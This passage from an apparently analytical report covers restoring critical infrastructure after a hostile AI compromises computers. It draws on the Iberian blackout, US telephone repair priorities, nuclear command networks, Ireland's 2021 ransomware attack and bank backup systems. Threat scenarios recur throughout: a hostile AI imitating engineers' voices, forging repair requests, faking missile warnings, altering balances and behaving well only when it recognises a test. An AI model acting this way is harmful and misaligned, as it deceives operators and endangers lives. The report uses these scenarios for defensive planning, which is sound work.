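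Delays of this kind can reinforce each other. If a crew can't call in, it can't safely connect the next district. The mobile masts in that district stay without mains power and drain their batteries, which puts more crews out of contact. Héctor Esteban González, head of the telecommunications engineering school at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Why telecommunications were so vulnerable during the blackout* (2025) that communication depends on the entire path a signal takes. Two people with charged phones still can't talk if one relay between them has failed.

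Larger batteries help, but they may not outlast a long blackout. In June 2026, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026) announced that Spanish operators would have to maintain mobile coverage for 75% of the population for four hours. A decree due by the end of the year would phase in the requirement. But in 2025, restoring half of Spain's electricity demand took eleven hours, so many of those batteries would have run out well before the power returned.

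A Portuguese parliamentary group wants hospitals and emergency services to have 72 hours of backup power and other critical sites to have 24, according to Newswav's *'It felt like the world was ending'*. The group also wants to raise the limit on fuel storage at such sites from 500 litres to 3,000, Euronews (2026) reports. Three days of backup power would have been ample in the April 2025 blackout, but far too little in the Plum Island scenario, where the power had been off for a month.

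A small voice network with its own power supply would let operators coordinate the restart before the grid can power the telephone network. They would put radios in the control rooms, at the black-start stations and at the first substations on the route between them, with relays on high ground where hills block the signal. If a relay uses 50 watts on average, it needs 3.6 kilowatt-hours for three days, which half a dozen large lead-acid batteries can supply. A solar panel or small generator could keep it going indefinitely. The network can be small because it only has to serve the people restarting the grid. Once they have restored power to a telephone exchange, it can serve everyone else.

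The radios are also much easier to check than a mobile network, and simple analogue ones contain no computer. However, outsiders can listen and talk on an analogue radio channel. A hostile AI with access to a transmitter could imitate an engineer's voice and order a crew to close the wrong breaker. Crews would need printed lists of code words to prove who they were. They should also read each instruction back before acting on it, which catches honest mistakes as well.

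This voice network should be restored before the grid, because restarting the grid depends on it. The public mobile and data networks can wait until they have power and somebody has checked their cores. Containment may require keeping them off anyway.

### A legal ranking of circuits

The Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) system sets the legal order in which American telephone companies repair damaged circuits. It replaced an earlier priority scheme, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency. The rules are in *Appendix A to Part 64*, from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the companies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assigns each eligible circuit a repair level from 1, the highest, to 5.

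| Category | Examples of what the circuits support | Interruption that does serious harm | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security leadership | Presidential communications, military command critical to national survival, talks to stop a war | A few minutes | 1 |
| National security posture and attack warning | Attack warning, command of military forces, intelligence, continuity of government | A few minutes to a day | 2 to 5 |
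| Public health, safety, law and order | Hospitals, police, public utilities, air traffic control | A few minutes to a day | 3 to 5 |
| Public welfare and the economy | Food distribution, banking and credit, environmental hazards | A few minutes to a day | 4 to 5 |

These four categories cover what the FCC calls essential services. The FCC has a separate emergency category for new circuits needed immediately, such as a line to a disaster headquarters. Companies install these before all other new circuits, under a special level E that lapses after 30 days unless DHS extends it.

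Under the FCC's rules, a telephone company must restore the circuits its technicians use to control and repair the network before any other service, even the President's, and may not take them away for another customer. The FCC thus put the circuits that other repairs depend on first, and ranked users by importance only after them. A grid operator following the same principle would restore its crews' radios before it restored power to any ministry.

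Federal agencies apply to DHS directly. State and local governments, foreign governments and private companies need a federal agency to sponsor them, though an applicant that can't find a sponsor may apply on its own and explain why it has none. A hospital could qualify this way. The Office of Emergency Communications' *Telecommunications Service Priority Operations Guide* (2016) allowed officials 30 days to act on a request, so most users need to get their priority level before an emergency begins. Users must justify their levels again at least every three years, which stops the list from filling up with circuits that no longer need priority.

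A company with no spare capacity can take a circuit from a customer who has no priority, without asking. After that, it can take circuits from priority users, starting with those at the lowest level. Throughout, it must leave a reasonable number of ordinary lines for the public.

The reason for putting national leadership first is fairly clear from the FCC's rules, which limit the category to services essential to national survival if nuclear attack threatens or occurs, and the control circuits needed to repair other priority services. A President might have only minutes to respond to a reported attack, too little time to wait for repairs.

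It is harder to explain why attack warning and military command can rank above hospitals. The FCC gives the same range of tolerable interruption, from a few minutes to a day, for all three lower categories, so urgency can't explain the ranking. It reflects a judgement that losing a war would be worse than losing a hospital's telephone line. That is probably true, but whether it justifies the ranking depends on how likely the war is. The levels also overlap, so DHS could give a hospital level 3 and a military mobilisation office level 5, and a repair crew would go to the hospital first.

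TSP would be useful after an attack by a hostile AI mainly as a model of how to settle such arguments in advance. Some of its rules would be dangerous to follow as written. Companies must not delay an emergency request to verify it, and they may accept priorities directly from users when nobody can reach the FCC or DHS. Both rules make sense after an earthquake, but a hostile AI could exploit them by sending forged requests that tie up repair crews or restore a circuit it wants to use.

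The ranking also doesn't account for the state of the equipment at either end of a circuit. If a technician restores a level 1 line between a clean computer and a compromised one, the adversary could use it to reinfect the clean one. Sometimes a line can't be restored separately from others. The FCC accepts that repairing a shared cable may restore low-priority services along with, or even before, high-priority ones. To use the ranking safely, somebody would have to add whether the equipment at each end had passed a check, and disconnect the unchecked equipment before repairing the cable.

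### The network for nuclear orders

The US armed forces have tried to reduce one of their functions to its essentials. Larsen (2020) traces the Minimum Essential Emergency Communications Network (MEECN) to 1958, when President Eisenhower ordered the creation of an emergency network as the number of American nuclear weapons was growing fast. The U.S. Department of Defense says MEECN's purpose today is to support the connection from the President and the Secretary of Defense to the forces that would carry out a nuclear attack.

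MEECN mainly carries emergency action messages, which are short, urgent orders from the country's leaders. It is part of a larger system called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, which also includes the radars that watch for incoming missiles. The essential parts of the nuclear function are therefore detecting an attack and sending an order. MEECN leaves out most of what armed forces use computers for, such as pay, maintenance, supplies and routine correspondence. However, one of the terminals that the U.S. Department of Defense lists can also send non-nuclear orders and other urgent messages.

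Even a function this narrow was hard to keep small. Larsen writes that the Air Force and the Navy ignored presidential direction and built incompatible systems, each able to reach only its own forces. Auditors would have had to check two systems when one might have been enough. CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* describes several parallel paths, some wired and some wireless, so that messages can still get through after an attack destroys part of the network. This redundancy is a sensible protection against bombs, but every extra path gives auditors more to check.

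A later upgrade was easier to audit in one respect, because its 50 receiving systems were identical. Fox (2005), in *Product center finishes $250 million comm program*, reports that the Air Force had installed the last of them in the launch control centres for its Minuteman missiles. That works out at about $5 million each. Auditors could study one system thoroughly and then check that the other 49 matched it. However, a flaw in the design would affect all 50, so this approach depends heavily on the first study.

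### Floppy disks and modernisation

Until 2019, a system that passed orders to American nuclear forces used computers from the 1970s and 8-inch floppy disks. People often said its age kept it secure, and they were partly right. The computers had no internet connection, so an attacker could not reach them remotely. Each disk held roughly a megabyte at most, which left little room to hide anything.

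Most of the protection came from isolation, though, and a new computer with no network connection would also have that protection. Old disks don't stop a person with access to the room from swapping one for another, and they don't protect against false information that reaches the system from a newer computer elsewhere. Old equipment also becomes hard to repair as spare parts and the people who understand it disappear, and both would be scarce after a general compromise.

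The Air Force replaced the floppy disks with solid-state storage in 2019. Other programmes had already replaced 1960s receivers on command aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of $154 billion for maintaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 to 2034, or about $15 billion a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) devotes a chapter to the future of AI in these systems.

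New equipment should fail less often and be easier to maintain. But it is also likely to contain far more code than a machine that started from a floppy disk, so it would be harder to check after a compromise. The armed forces could offset this by keeping a plain receiver and a printed procedure at each site that must receive orders, and testing them regularly with the newer equipment switched off.

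### How early should defence come?

Nuclear deterrence depends on rivals believing that the United States could strike back under any circumstances, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026). If a country can no longer trust any of its computers, a rival has reason to doubt that it could strike back. The rival might attack while it had the chance, or make threats it would not otherwise dare to make. Its response would depend partly on whether its own computers were also compromised. A hostile AI that had spread through one country's computers could well be in its rival's too, and the rival's generals might then be more frightened than tempted to take advantage.

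False warnings are a more immediate danger, and they have happened without any adversary. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. Both times, staff checked the warnings against radar and satellite data and found no missiles, and nobody launched anything. A hostile AI that controlled the displays could fake a more convincing attack, and it might also falsify the sensor data that staff use to check warnings. Acting on a false warning could kill millions of people within an hour, and the order in which hospitals and banks were restored would matter little afterwards.

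This strongly supports giving defence an early claim, but only on the equipment that prevents such a mistake. Armed forces would probably ask for much more. TSP's second category already covers the command of military forces, mobilisation, intelligence and space operations, and a determined official could argue that it covers most of a defence ministry's work. The armed forces could describe each request as vital to national survival, and civilians would have little basis for disagreeing.

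Secrecy makes a request for priority harder to refuse. An auditor without a security clearance can't examine a classified system, and few of the already scarce auditors would have one. The armed forces might check their own systems, but then outsiders couldn't tell whether they had done it well or used more people than they needed. Civilian organisations can be secretive too. The Spanish government asked 67 organisations for permission to publish the information they had supplied about the blackout, and only one agreed.

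Some of this secrecy is justified in normal times. The FCC requires telephone companies to protect information about priority circuits, since a list of the most important ones would help an attacker choose targets. But a hostile AI that has had access to the computers holding such lists may well have copied them. If so, continued secrecy would hinder the people trying to help more than it would hinder the AI.

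A reasonable compromise would give priority to a short, fixed list of defence functions. The list would include a way to check warnings directly against sensors without using the suspect displays, one verified channel for orders, and a line to rival governments so that leaders can ask about a suspicious warning before they respond. The FCC's highest priority category already includes communications for talks that could prevent or limit a war. These functions do not require restoring all of NC3, and because some of the equipment was designed to work in isolation, auditors may be able to inspect it in place instead of replacing it.

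Other military requests would compete with civilian ones for whatever trusted equipment and staff remained. Time limits would help to limit military demand. TSP's emergency priorities end after 30 days unless DHS renews them. A government could lend auditors to the armed forces on similar terms, and a civilian official who has seen the classified details could decide whether to extend the loan.

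## Medicine: the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service

In May 2021 Irish hospitals, unlike those in the Iberian blackout, had electricity throughout, but most of their computers were off, and some applications did not come back for four months.

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides Ireland's public health care at about 4,000 locations, including 54 acute hospitals. In 2021 it had more than 70,000 devices such as PCs and laptops, 4,500 servers, over 1,000 applications and about 350 IT staff. A criminal group attacked it with Conti, a type of ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. According to HHS, the US health department, this was the largest known attack on a health service's computers. The fullest account is *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a 157-page independent review that the HSE's board commissioned from the consultancy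 PwC.

### The decision to switch everything off

The attackers got in on 18 March, when someone opened a malicious Excel file attached to an email. On 31 March antivirus software on that person's computer detected two of the attackers' tools, but the HSE had set the software to monitor such tools without blocking them. On 12 May a hospital warned the HSE about suspicious activity coming from the HSE's network. HSE staff investigated and wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source.

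The ransomware ran at about 01:00 on Friday 14 May. Hospitals began reporting failures at 02:50. On a call at 05:10, the HSE's network specialists decided to cut all the national health network's internal and external connections. By 10:00 the chief operating officer and the chief information officer had decided to switch off the servers too.

The HSE had little choice but to shut down its whole network, because the network was mostly undivided. It was designed that way so that staff could easily reach the applications they needed, but an intruder in one part could also move through the rest. PwC judged a total shutdown the most pragmatic option, partly because the HSE had never planned or rehearsed closing off one part at a time.

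Investigators found that the attackers had broken into 180 systems and encrypted files on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. HSE managers gave a much higher figure, 80% of the IT environment. The investigators' count is a minimum, because staff had restored or rebuilt some machines before anyone could examine them. But 3,500 workstations is only 5% of 70,000, so many of the machines that were shut down were probably undamaged. They had to stay off because nobody could tell which ones were safe.

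The shutdown stopped the attackers because they were working over the internet and their ransomware could not spread by itself. A hostile AI might have copies running inside the hospitals that would keep working after the internet connection was cut. Staff would then have to switch machines off one by one and keep them off.

The HSE also lost its email and networked telephones, which it needed to organise the recovery. Staff used mobile phones, fax machines and face-to-face meetings instead, but the HSE had no central list of their contact details. The communications team posted instructions on the public website, which still worked because the HSE had made it less dependent on HSE systems in response to earlier IT failures.

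### Care on paper

On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Emergency care continued, and the ambulance service was unaffected. The COVID-19 vaccination system ran in the cloud, separately from the HSE's network, and was offline for only a few hours. The national system for reporting infectious diseases fared much worse: COVID-19 reporting from it was due to resume only on 2 September. (South Korea also needed a workaround for disease surveillance after its data centre fire in 2025.)

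Laboratories kept working, but slowly. Clinicians wrote test requests by hand, runners carried them to the laboratory with the samples, and the results came back the same way. Hospitals tracked beds on whiteboards and in spreadsheets on standalone laptops. When staff couldn't find a patient's record, they issued a temporary number, which someone later had to match to the right person.

Hospitals found it hard to keep track of patients' identities and whereabouts on paper. One hospital couldn't see its appointments, so it didn't know what to do with patients who arrived without their letters. A surgeon rang a family doctor looking for a patient due for surgery, but the patient had already had the operation. Four maternity hospitals that kept electronic records switched to paper charts. They had planned for a short outage, but as the weeks passed, being unable to see patients' histories put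 care at greater risk.

Radiotherapy stopped at all five HSE centres. A radiotherapy plan sets the angles, shapes and doses of the beams to hit a tumour while sparing the organs around it, and patients usually have many sessions under the same plan. Without the plans, hospitals needed new scans to continue treatment safely. Some sent patients to private clinics for the scans, which would not be an option if the clinics' computers were suspect too.

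PwC found that services already using paper records were arguably the best equipped to keep going. Community staff adapted quickly for this reason, while some hospital staff had never worked with paper records and risked missing information because the layout was unfamiliar. PwC took this as a sign of how much the health service needs to modernise. That may well be right for ordinary years, but replacing paper records would also remove a fallback that worked during the attack.

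### What came back first

Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, was one of the first systems to return. It holds the list of users and machines and controls who can log in to what, so many other applications can't work without it. The HSE recovered its main Active Directory domain within days. It probably helped that the HSE had a written plan for recovering Active Directory from ransomware on this scale, which it had for no other part of its IT.

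Even so, staff could not access the patient administration system for more than two weeks because of delays in restoring Active Directory and Citrix, which lets staff use a central application from their own screens.

Restoring an identity system without checking it also risks the failure NIST describes, in which an intruder keeps a powerful account and undoes the rebuild. The Irish attackers had taken over many such accounts, including 26 that could administer a whole domain. Hospitals could avoid this risk on their most important machines by giving each one its own local password. The shared directory could then wait until auditors had time to check it.

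The national imaging system, which stores and shares scans, was another early priority, and one large hospital had it back within about a week. The HSE began handing out clean laptops on 19 May. On 24 May it issued a "go-to-green" process, a set of conditions that every system had to meet before rejoining the network. At least one suspect machine had already been reconnected before the investigators cleared it.

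The HSE's progress reports give the share restored at one, two and three months:

| | 14 June | 20 July | 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers decrypted | 47% | 94% | 100% |
| Acute hospital applications | 48% | 85% | 95% |
| Community service applications | 40% | 94% | 98% |
| Business applications | 64% | 79% | 91% |

By 21 September the HSE had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. This was 130 days after the attack, compared with an average of 70 days to restore service, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General.

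After a month, the HSE had restored a much larger share of its business applications than of its clinical ones, although it meant to put patient care first. The business applications may have been easier to restore. The HSE worked on national systems before local ones, so hospitals and community services with their own non-standard equipment waited longer. The percentages also count a minor application the same as the national imaging system, so they are a poor measure of how much care had resumed.

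### Setting priorities without a plan

The HSE had no complete list of its applications, let alone a ranked one. IT staff started with seven clinical applications from a list drawn up to comply with a European law on network security. Meanwhile, others worked out what the remaining applications were for, who owned them and which servers they ran on, sometimes by asking the suppliers.

From 19 May, staff began revising the list to reflect clinical priorities. By day 11 the stated aim was to restore whole services that patients needed, along with everything those services depended on. Staff sorted applications into national core systems, major clinical systems and other priorities, and revised the groups at daily meetings. They tried to rank each system by how well its workaround was performing and how long staff could keep it up. This is a sensible rule for any triage of computers, because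 it gives lower priority to vital functions that people can perform by hand.

The ranking paid too little attention to connections between systems. Teams reported applications as "green" when they did not yet work because something they relied on was still down. Some small applications that community services used to contact patients and carers were ranked too low because nobody had realised that critical services depended on them. Email also caused more trouble than might be expected in a hospital. Many staff got their email back with empty mailboxes, which slowed the recovery of other systems, and the help desk had received more than 38,000 requests about email by late September.

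Nobody had clear authority to settle disputes. The national crisis management team met at 08:30 on the first day, and a group under it that assessed clinical and operational risks came to strongly influence the order of restoration. But many Irish hospitals are state-funded and independently owned, and their agreements with the HSE did not cover who could decide what in a crisis. Some hospitals complained that the HSE had disconnected national systems without considering what depended on them. Others went against its guidance when they thought this was better for their patients. The HSE asked the Defence Forces for help, and from 18 May they set up a system for passing information and decisions between teams, which many of those involved thought critical.

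One hospital acted alone after the HSE had told everyone to power down and wait. It hired an outside firm to check its systems, got the all-clear, and was providing critical radiotherapy again within the first week. But PwC lists it among the hospitals where investigators found encrypted files, so the firm either cleared only part of the network or missed something. Patients benefited from the early restart, and it seems to have done no harm in this attack. If a hostile AI had still been active, the hospital might have reinfected others, so a local team should be free to restart a machine but not to reconnect it.

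### The attackers' key

On 20 May the attackers posted a link to a decryption tool, although the government had refused to pay. The HSE's incident response company tested the tool, worked out how it functioned and built a more stable version, which the HSE used across its systems.

Until then, staff had been trying to restore from backups. The attackers had encrypted some of the online backups, and the HSE had copied data to offline tape only periodically. The backup equipment was meant mainly for recovering one system at a time, and the backups would have restored different systems to different dates. The HSE stopped restoring from backups once the key arrived. PwC thought recovery without the key would very likely have taken considerably longer, and some data would have been lost. It could not say with confidence that every service would have recovered at all.

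Even with the key, decrypting every server took about three months. A hostile AI would have no reason to provide a key, and decryption alone would not make a machine trustworthy. If checking each of the 70,000 devices took four hours of skilled work, the total would be 280,000 hours. The HSE's 350 IT staff would need 20 weeks to do this, working 40 hours a week and doing nothing else. But the HSE had only about 15 people in security roles, who would need about nine years working the same hours. Two of them were students, and PwC found that the group lacked the expertise for the work it already had.

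Ransomware makes its damage obvious, but a hostile AI could leave the files readable and change a recorded blood group or delete an allergy. Staff would then have to check important entries against an old printout, or ask the patient and repeat the test.

### What losing computers does to patients

PwC found too little data to measure the attack's effect on Irish patients. Many records were still on paper, and the pandemic and a shortage of consultant doctors were disrupting care at the same time.

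An estimate of ransomware's effect on deaths comes from England, where WannaCry infected more than 80 hospitals in May 2017. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* mainly examined whether sharing records between family doctors and hospitals improved care, but its statistical model also included whether WannaCry had affected each hospital. In 2017 affected hospitals scored 7.3 points higher on a mortality index (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1).

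If 100 on that index means as many deaths as expected, this would be about 7% more deaths over the year, or more than three and a half weeks' worth. WannaCry disrupted hospitals for about a week, so deaths in that week would have had to more than quadruple, which is hard to believe. More likely, hospitals with vulnerable computers also had other problems that the model did not capture.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and found 132 distinct harms to patients, then added 184 from Reddit posts that clinicians had checked for relevance. The total of 316 doesn't show how often patients come to harm, because the study counted reports and had no comparison group. Many of the Reddit posts are also personal accounts that would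 be hard to verify.

The catalogue is more useful for showing which patients are at risk. Delays of minutes or hours can decide the outcome for people with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries. People with cancer or diabetes, and those who rely on community prescriptions, are vulnerable because their care depends on computers and their condition can worsen quickly. Straw and colleagues also trace harms to particular equipment, including the linear accelerators that deliver radiotherapy and the networks that carry readings from fetal monitors. The Reddit posts added failures that a hospital's IT department might not think of, such as electronic door locks that kept staff from giving life-saving treatment.

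Ransomware attacks elsewhere have been linked to patient deaths. In 2019 an Alabama hospital lost its computers for eight days, according to *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*, a review of media coverage. Staff could not monitor fetal heartbeats as usual, and a lawsuit alleged that a baby died from brain damage she suffered at birth. In 2024 attackers hit Synnovis, which runs laboratories for London hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of harm from cancelled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death.

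Hospitals under attack usually send patients elsewhere, which moves some of the disruption to nearby hospitals, as *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* describes. After a national compromise, no nearby hospital would be unaffected, so the harm could be considerably worse than in any of these cases.

### How long paper lasts

The times below are rough judgements based on the Irish experience and the reported harms. They assume that a hospital has electricity and enough staff.

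| Task | How long staff can manage without networked computers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Community and routine ward care | Weeks or longer | Slow work and copying errors |
| Prescribing | Weeks, with an up-to-date list of medicines and allergies | Missing history |
| Urgent blood tests | Weeks, if the analysers work on their own | Carrying samples and results by hand |
| Fetal monitoring | Weeks, with a midwife at the bedside | Too few midwives to watch everyone |
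| Matching patients to records and appointments | Days | Mix-ups accumulate |
| Urgent scans | Days, using the scanner's own screen | No earlier scans and no remote specialist |
| Radiotherapy | Not at all | No safe manual way to plan or deliver it |

Radiotherapy needs trusted computers more than anything else in the table, but it isn't the most urgent, since a stroke patient may need a scan within the hour. Most radiotherapy patients can wait a few days, though long gaps in treatment give a tumour time to recover.

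### A minimal core for medicine

Hospitals can leave most of their applications off for weeks. A candidate minimal core for an acute hospital would have these parts:

- A standalone laptop, and a spare, with a list of patients, their medicines, allergies and blood groups. The hospital would need to save and print this list regularly before any attack.
- One analyser for blood chemistry and one for blood counts, disconnected from the network, with staff matching blood for transfusion by hand.
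- One CT scanner that works from its own console.
- A telephone or radio link to ambulances and other hospitals.

Regional centres would add radiotherapy, with one planning computer and one linear accelerator each. Bedside monitors, ventilators and drug pumps would stay in use but be disconnected from the network. There was no evidence that the 2021 attackers had compromised medical devices directly, but a hostile AI might, so nurses would have to check the readings against the patient's condition and keep simple manual equipment within reach.

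The core would need only six machines per hospital, counting the link as one. That makes 324 for Ireland's 54 acute hospitals, less than half a per cent of the HSE's devices. If each machine took eight hours to check, 15 competent auditors could check them all in a little over four weeks. Checking a CT scanner would probably take much longer if someone had to read all its code.

Hospitals can reduce this work by checking some machines' output instead of their inner workings. Laboratories already test analysers with samples whose contents they know, and medical physicists measure a linear accelerator's beam with separate instruments. A hostile AI might behave well whenever it recognised a test, so staff should disguise some of the known samples as patients' samples and measure the beam at the settings planned for real patients. CT scanners are harder to test this way, because software that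 gives a correct image of a test object could still hide a bleed in a patient's brain.

There is therefore a strong case for using the first trusted machines for blood testing and urgent scanning, soon after the radios and field equipment needed to restart the grid. Radiotherapy should follow within days at one or two centres, even if patients have to travel. Patient administration can run from the printed list for a while, but it should come back before email, waiting lists and most business systems, because the risk of treating the wrong patient grows each day staff work on paper.

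## Finance: bank data vaults and emergency payment systems

A hospital that runs on printed lists still has to buy food, medicines and diesel, and it will eventually have to pay its suppliers. But banks' computers do several jobs, some of which can wait far longer than others.

### Which jobs can wait

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Finland's financial authorities realised that they could not quickly protect every system against every threat. They therefore started with everyday payments (debit cards, bank transfers and cash withdrawals) and left the capital markets for later. Välimäki (2023), a board member of Finland's central bank, explained this choice in a speech, *Finland's experiences with sector-wide backup solutions*. Välimäki also asked how long society could function without finance flowing to borrowers, but did not answer the question.

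The waiting times below are rough judgements for a country that has some electricity and voice communications.

| Job | How long it can wait | What can fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a record of who owns what | Customers can go days without access, but the record must survive | Copies stored offline |
| Paying for food, medicine and fuel | About a week | Cash, offline cards, rationing |
| Paying benefits and wages | A few days for the poorest households, up to a month for others | Cash advances |
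| Settling debts between banks | Days, or weeks if the central bank guarantees the debts | Paper records of what each bank owes |
| Trading shares and bonds | Weeks or longer | Closing the markets |

Benefit payments are more urgent than most wage payments. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi eräistä huoltovarmuuden turvaamisen järjestelyistä rahoitusalalla* (2022), the bill that created Finland's emergency payment system, warns that even short delays hurt people who live on minimum benefits. Finland's social insurance institution makes about 40 million benefit payments a year, worth some €15 billion.

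The bill also describes Estonia's rules for minimum service in an emergency. Banks there must settle payments with one another at least once a day, keep at least 10% of their cash machines working, and provide at least 70% of an average day's service. The 70% requirement would be far too much to expect after a general compromise. Daily settlement is more realistic, since clerks could do it from paper totals.

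### How Sheltered Harbor works

A bank that loses its record of who owns what can't do any of its other jobs. American banks and brokerages created Sheltered Harbor, a shared standard for storing and recovering customers' accounts, to guard against this. It works as follows:

1. Each night the bank copies its customers' account data into a standard format. ICBA, which represents small American banks, says that banks also copy other vital data.
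2. Software prepares the files for storage. In the version sold by Veritas, the package contains the account files, a manifest listing them, and a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so if anyone alters the file afterwards, the code no longer matches.
3. The software encrypts the data with one key and then encrypts that key with another. In the design that Veritas (2023) describes, the Sheltered Harbor keys never leave a separate key-management system.
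4. The bank puts the encrypted copy in a vault that nobody can alter and that is completely separate from its other systems, including its ordinary backups. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also checks incoming data for malware in its version.
5. The vaulting software sends a message to Sheltered Harbor's monitoring log to confirm that it has made the copy.
6. If the bank can't operate, a restoration platform that it chose in advance recovers the data from the vault. Customers regain access to their money there while the bank rebuilds, according to the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*.

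The platform could belong to another bank or to a company that runs banking software. The common format lets the platform load the accounts without first rebuilding the failed bank's own programs. After a general compromise, the format would also save audit time, since auditors could check one program that reads it instead of every bank's core systems.

Cohesity, another supplier, says the aim is to restore essential services within hours, even if all the bank's critical systems and backups have failed. There is little experience to test this against. David Edelman of Citigroup told the 2018 workshop that full recoveries were extremely rare, according to the National Academies proceedings. Even when banks collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that bought them could still use the failed banks' computers and data.

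Sheltered Harbor leaves out several things that a country would need. A nightly copy misses any payments made since the night before. The vault holds only records, so the platform still needs working card networks and a way to settle with other banks. If the AI destroys the key-management system, nobody can read the vault, so a bank could keep a spare set of keys offline in a safe.

The biggest omission is a trustworthy system to restore the data to. Sheltered Harbor suits a disaster at one bank, when the rest of the industry can help. If every bank is suspect, the restoration platforms are suspect too. The vault's isolation would also need checking. According to Veritas's documentation, the vault-side server needs an open connection to the bank's main backup server so that it can report that the vault has received a copy. The connection runs outward from the vault, which is the safer direction,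 but an auditor would still have to confirm that nothing could come back through it.

### Why a wrong balance is worse than a missing one

A vault's hash shows that nobody has changed a file since the software calculated the hash, but it can't show that the balances in the file were correct. If a hostile AI altered some balances in the afternoon, that night's copy would contain the altered figures and pass every check.

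At the 2018 workshop, Eric Grosse, an independent consultant, asked Edelman whether a catastrophe at one bank would affect all the others, given how often money moves between them. Fred Schneider of Cornell University asked what would happen if nobody noticed it for several days. Edelman replied that resetting one bank's accounts to the previous day is simple, and that banks could do it long before Sheltered Harbor existed. Going back several days is also possible, but it can affect other banks and require a wider recovery. The industry holds exercises to practise this.

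Suppose malware adds $5,000 to a builder's account on Monday. On Tuesday the builder pays a timber merchant who uses a second bank, and on Wednesday the merchant pays staff who use a third. If the first bank had found the error on Monday night, it could have corrected the balance before anyone spent the money. By Friday the money belongs to people who earned it. Restoring the first bank's balances to Monday morning's would also erase every genuine payment its customers made that week.

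The number of payments to examine grows with each day of delay. A bank with a million customers who each make two payments a day would have ten million to examine after five days and 200 million after 100 days, Roxey's average time for noticing an intruder in industrial controls.

Bob Blakley, also of Citigroup, was more reassuring. He argued that banks reconcile their records with one another every day, and securities trades then typically took three days to settle, so a bad event at one institution would not necessarily spread through the industry. US markets have since cut the usual settlement time to one day, which leaves less time to catch a false trade. And because daily reconciliation compares what banks owe each other, it would not reveal an AI that moved money between two customers of the same bank.

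An outage is at least obvious, and it stops people from adding to the damage. When balances are wrong, people keep spending and lending based on them. Customers who have lost money will complain, but those who have gained money may not report the error.

A bank with millions of accounts couldn't check everything after an attack, although it could ask customers to bring in old paper statements when a balance is in dispute. Heather Adkins told the workshop about a small organisation that recovered "perfectly" from an espionage attack by replacing all its hardware, reinstalling all its software and verifying all its data by hand, but it had to close for a month. If a bank suspects that someone has tampered with its balances, it should therefore stop normal payments at once and switch to a slower method that limits how much anyone can spend.

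### Finland's emergency accounts

Finland closed its own system for transfers between banks in 2014, and many of its banks rely on critical computers abroad that they reach through undersea cables. A law passed in 2022 created two national backups. The Financial Stability Authority runs the one for accounts and debit cards, and the Bank of Finland runs the one for payments between banks.

The system works only if banks regularly report their customers' accounts and debit cards to the authority, according to the Bank of Finland's *Securing daily payments*. The authority already collected most of this information so that it could compensate depositors if a bank failed. If a serious disruption stops a bank from using its own systems, the government can activate the emergency accounts. The emergency system processes payments for the bank and returns the updated records when the bank recovers.

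Under Finland's emergency payment system, customers can make domestic transfers, pay by debit card and withdraw cash from some machines, but they can't use credit cards. The Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Securing daily payments* warns that moving the data may take a few days and that wages and benefits may arrive a few days late. Households would need another way to pay in the meantime. When only one provider fails, as Korea Post's banking service did after the 2025 data centre fire, people who also have an account with another provider can use that one.

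The act, Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki eräistä huoltovarmuuden turvaamisen järjestelyistä rahoitusalalla* (2022), sets no limit in euros or days and leaves the details of the service to a government decree. A separate emergency powers act lets the government cap withdrawals and transfers if needed to prevent a panic. Finland was preparing to replace that act in 2026, according to the European Central Bank (2026). The state paid €6.6 million to set up the emergency accounts, and a bank that has to use them pays the running costs. Because the system holds each customer's last reported balance, it should leave banks with fewer bad debts than cards that work offline.

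The emergency accounts are a good starting point for a minimal core because one national system would be much easier to audit than every bank's computers. But the authority gets its data from the banks, so any false balances would be copied into the backup. It would be safer if the authority also kept several months of older lists offline. Loading every bank's customers at once could also take far longer than the few days that officials expect in a disruption.

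### Sweden's offline cards

Sweden's fallback deals with a different failure, in which shops can't reach banks that may still be working. Since 1 July 2026, most adults with a Visa or Mastercard from seven major issuers have been able to buy essential goods without a data connection, according to *Offline card payments* (2026), a press release from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. The scheme covers food, medicines, and fuel at staffed petrol stations.

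The customer puts the card in the terminal and enters a PIN. The card's chip then approves the purchase itself, up to a preset limit, and the terminal stores the transaction. When the connection returns, the terminal sends its stored transactions to the shop's payment company. That company pays the shop, and the customer's bank takes the money from the account.

The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets out limits that banks, card networks and shops agreed to work towards. A customer can spend at least SEK 2,000 (about €200) per purchase at the card issuer's risk. The chip also keeps a running total, which should allow at least a week's essential shopping before the card has to go online again. Terminals should be able to store seven days of transactions. Contactless payments don't work offline, and neither do cards for people whose bank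 won't let them overdraw, including most under-18s.

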